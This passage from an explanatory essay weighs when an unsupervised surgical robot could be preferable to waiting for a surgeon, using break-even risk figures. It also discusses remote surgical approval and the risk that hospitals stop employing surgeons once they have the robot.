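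For a whole programme, the range of possible outcomes matters too. Among 1,000 patients, about 307 would die if they all waited for a surgeon. With the robot, either 100 or 600 would die, and there is a one-in-five chance of the higher figure, which is nearly 300 more deaths than if they had waited. Starting with a few patients would reduce this risk, because the first 20 would include either about two deaths or about 12, which are easy to tell apart.

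The average risk is hard to estimate from a few operations. One simple method treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start, which gives an estimated risk of 1/(n + 2) after n operations without a death. After two, the estimate is 25%, which is below the break-even risk for a three-hour wait. People who go by the average would therefore accept the robot after two successes, while those who want 95% confidence that its risk is below the break-even would wait for nine. In either case, the operations have to be on patients like this one.

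Caution applies to both choices, even though the precautionary principle seems to favour waiting for nine. In this example, sending the patient to the surgeon carries a 31% risk of death, and that figure is also uncertain. If the risk of dying were 5% an hour instead of 10%, the break-even r would be about 19%.

### Remote surgeons and faster transport

The robot has to be better than every other option the patient could have, and there may be a better option than a three-hour ambulance journey. If a helicopter cut the wait to an hour and a half, the break-even r would fall to 19%. A robot with a 25% risk of death would then be better than the ambulance but worse than the helicopter. Helicopters also carry patients having heart attacks or difficult births, whom this robot could not help. But they cannot fly in all weather or land safely in many battles.

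A remote surgeon is often an even better alternative. King's College London's *AI powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* reports that Dasgupta recently performed the United Kingdom's first long-distance robotic operation. Remote surgery lets a surgeon treat distant patients while remaining the chief decision-maker, provided the connection is fast and stable.

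Approving a robot's plan is less demanding than steering the robot, because delay hardly matters while it waits for approval. The surgeon could make the decisions from a distance while the robot carried out the movements.

This arrangement would also save surgeons' time. Suppose one surgeon covers 20 hospitals that together have two emergencies a day. If each emergency takes an hour of continuous supervision, the surgeon is busy for two hours in 24, and about one patient in 12 arrives while another is being treated. If the surgeon spends only five minutes approving each plan, about one patient in 144 arrives while the surgeon is busy.

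Remote approval would therefore remove much of the conflict between access and human control. It would not help patients who have no connection, or whose connection fails during the operation. Some would be on battlefields where an enemy jams the signal, and for them the choice is between an unsupervised robot and waiting.

### Could an emergency exception spread?

Even people who would accept the robot for such patients may worry that a rule allowing unsupervised surgery "when no surgeon is available" gives hospitals a reason not to keep one available. A small hospital might stop paying for a surgeon at night because it has the robot. Its surgeons would then see fewer emergencies, lose practice and perhaps leave, and the exception would begin to apply in the daytime as well.

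The break-even calculation makes this worse, because patients wait longer when their hospital closes its surgical service, and a longer wait raises the risk that is acceptable in a robot. A robot that was too dangerous for them before the closure can become their best option even if it hasn't improved.

To limit the problem, a regulator could define the exception by the expected wait for a surgeon and require hospitals to report every use, including why no surgeon was available. It could also refuse to count a shortage that the hospital created by cutting staff. The World Medical Association asks hospitals to keep clinicians able to perform essential tasks without AI, and says that using AI should not be a condition of a licence or payment. These rules would work only if someone enforced them against hospitals that are short of money.

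Supporters of the exception can answer that wider use would be welcome if the robot became as good as a surgeon. That is reasonable, but it would require more evidence. Nine operations without a death might justify using the robot where the nearest surgeon is three hours away, but by the same calculation, 59 would be needed where a surgeon is ready. The danger is that a hospital treats the nine operations as enough evidence to use the robot even when a surgeon is ready.

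### Where the positions part

People on all three sides can accept a robot that moves the instruments, and none of them defends a supervisor who approves plans without understanding them. When a surgeon is in the building, or a remote one can answer within seconds, they disagree mainly about how many of the robot's choices the surgeon should approve.

Supporters of requiring human approval disagree more deeply about why it matters. Some see it as a way to prevent errors, and they should be willing to give it up for patients who are more likely to die waiting for it than from the errors it would prevent. Jones and Bramstedt seem to allow for this when they say that a surgeon is necessary "for now". Others think that a machine should never decide to cut a person open, however good its record. For them no value of r is low enough, so more experiments will not change their minds.

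People who accept that evidence could settle whether to require a human in the loop still disagree about how much evidence is needed. Some worry more that a robot will kill a patient who would have lived, and others that the requirement will let a patient die when a robot would probably have helped. They also disagree about whether a medic, or an official who set the robot's rules months earlier, can take the surgeon's place as the human in the loop.

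The remaining disagreement is about whether hospitals can be trusted to keep hiring surgeons once they have the robot. Two people who accept every figure in the break-even table could still reach opposite conclusions if they differ on this.
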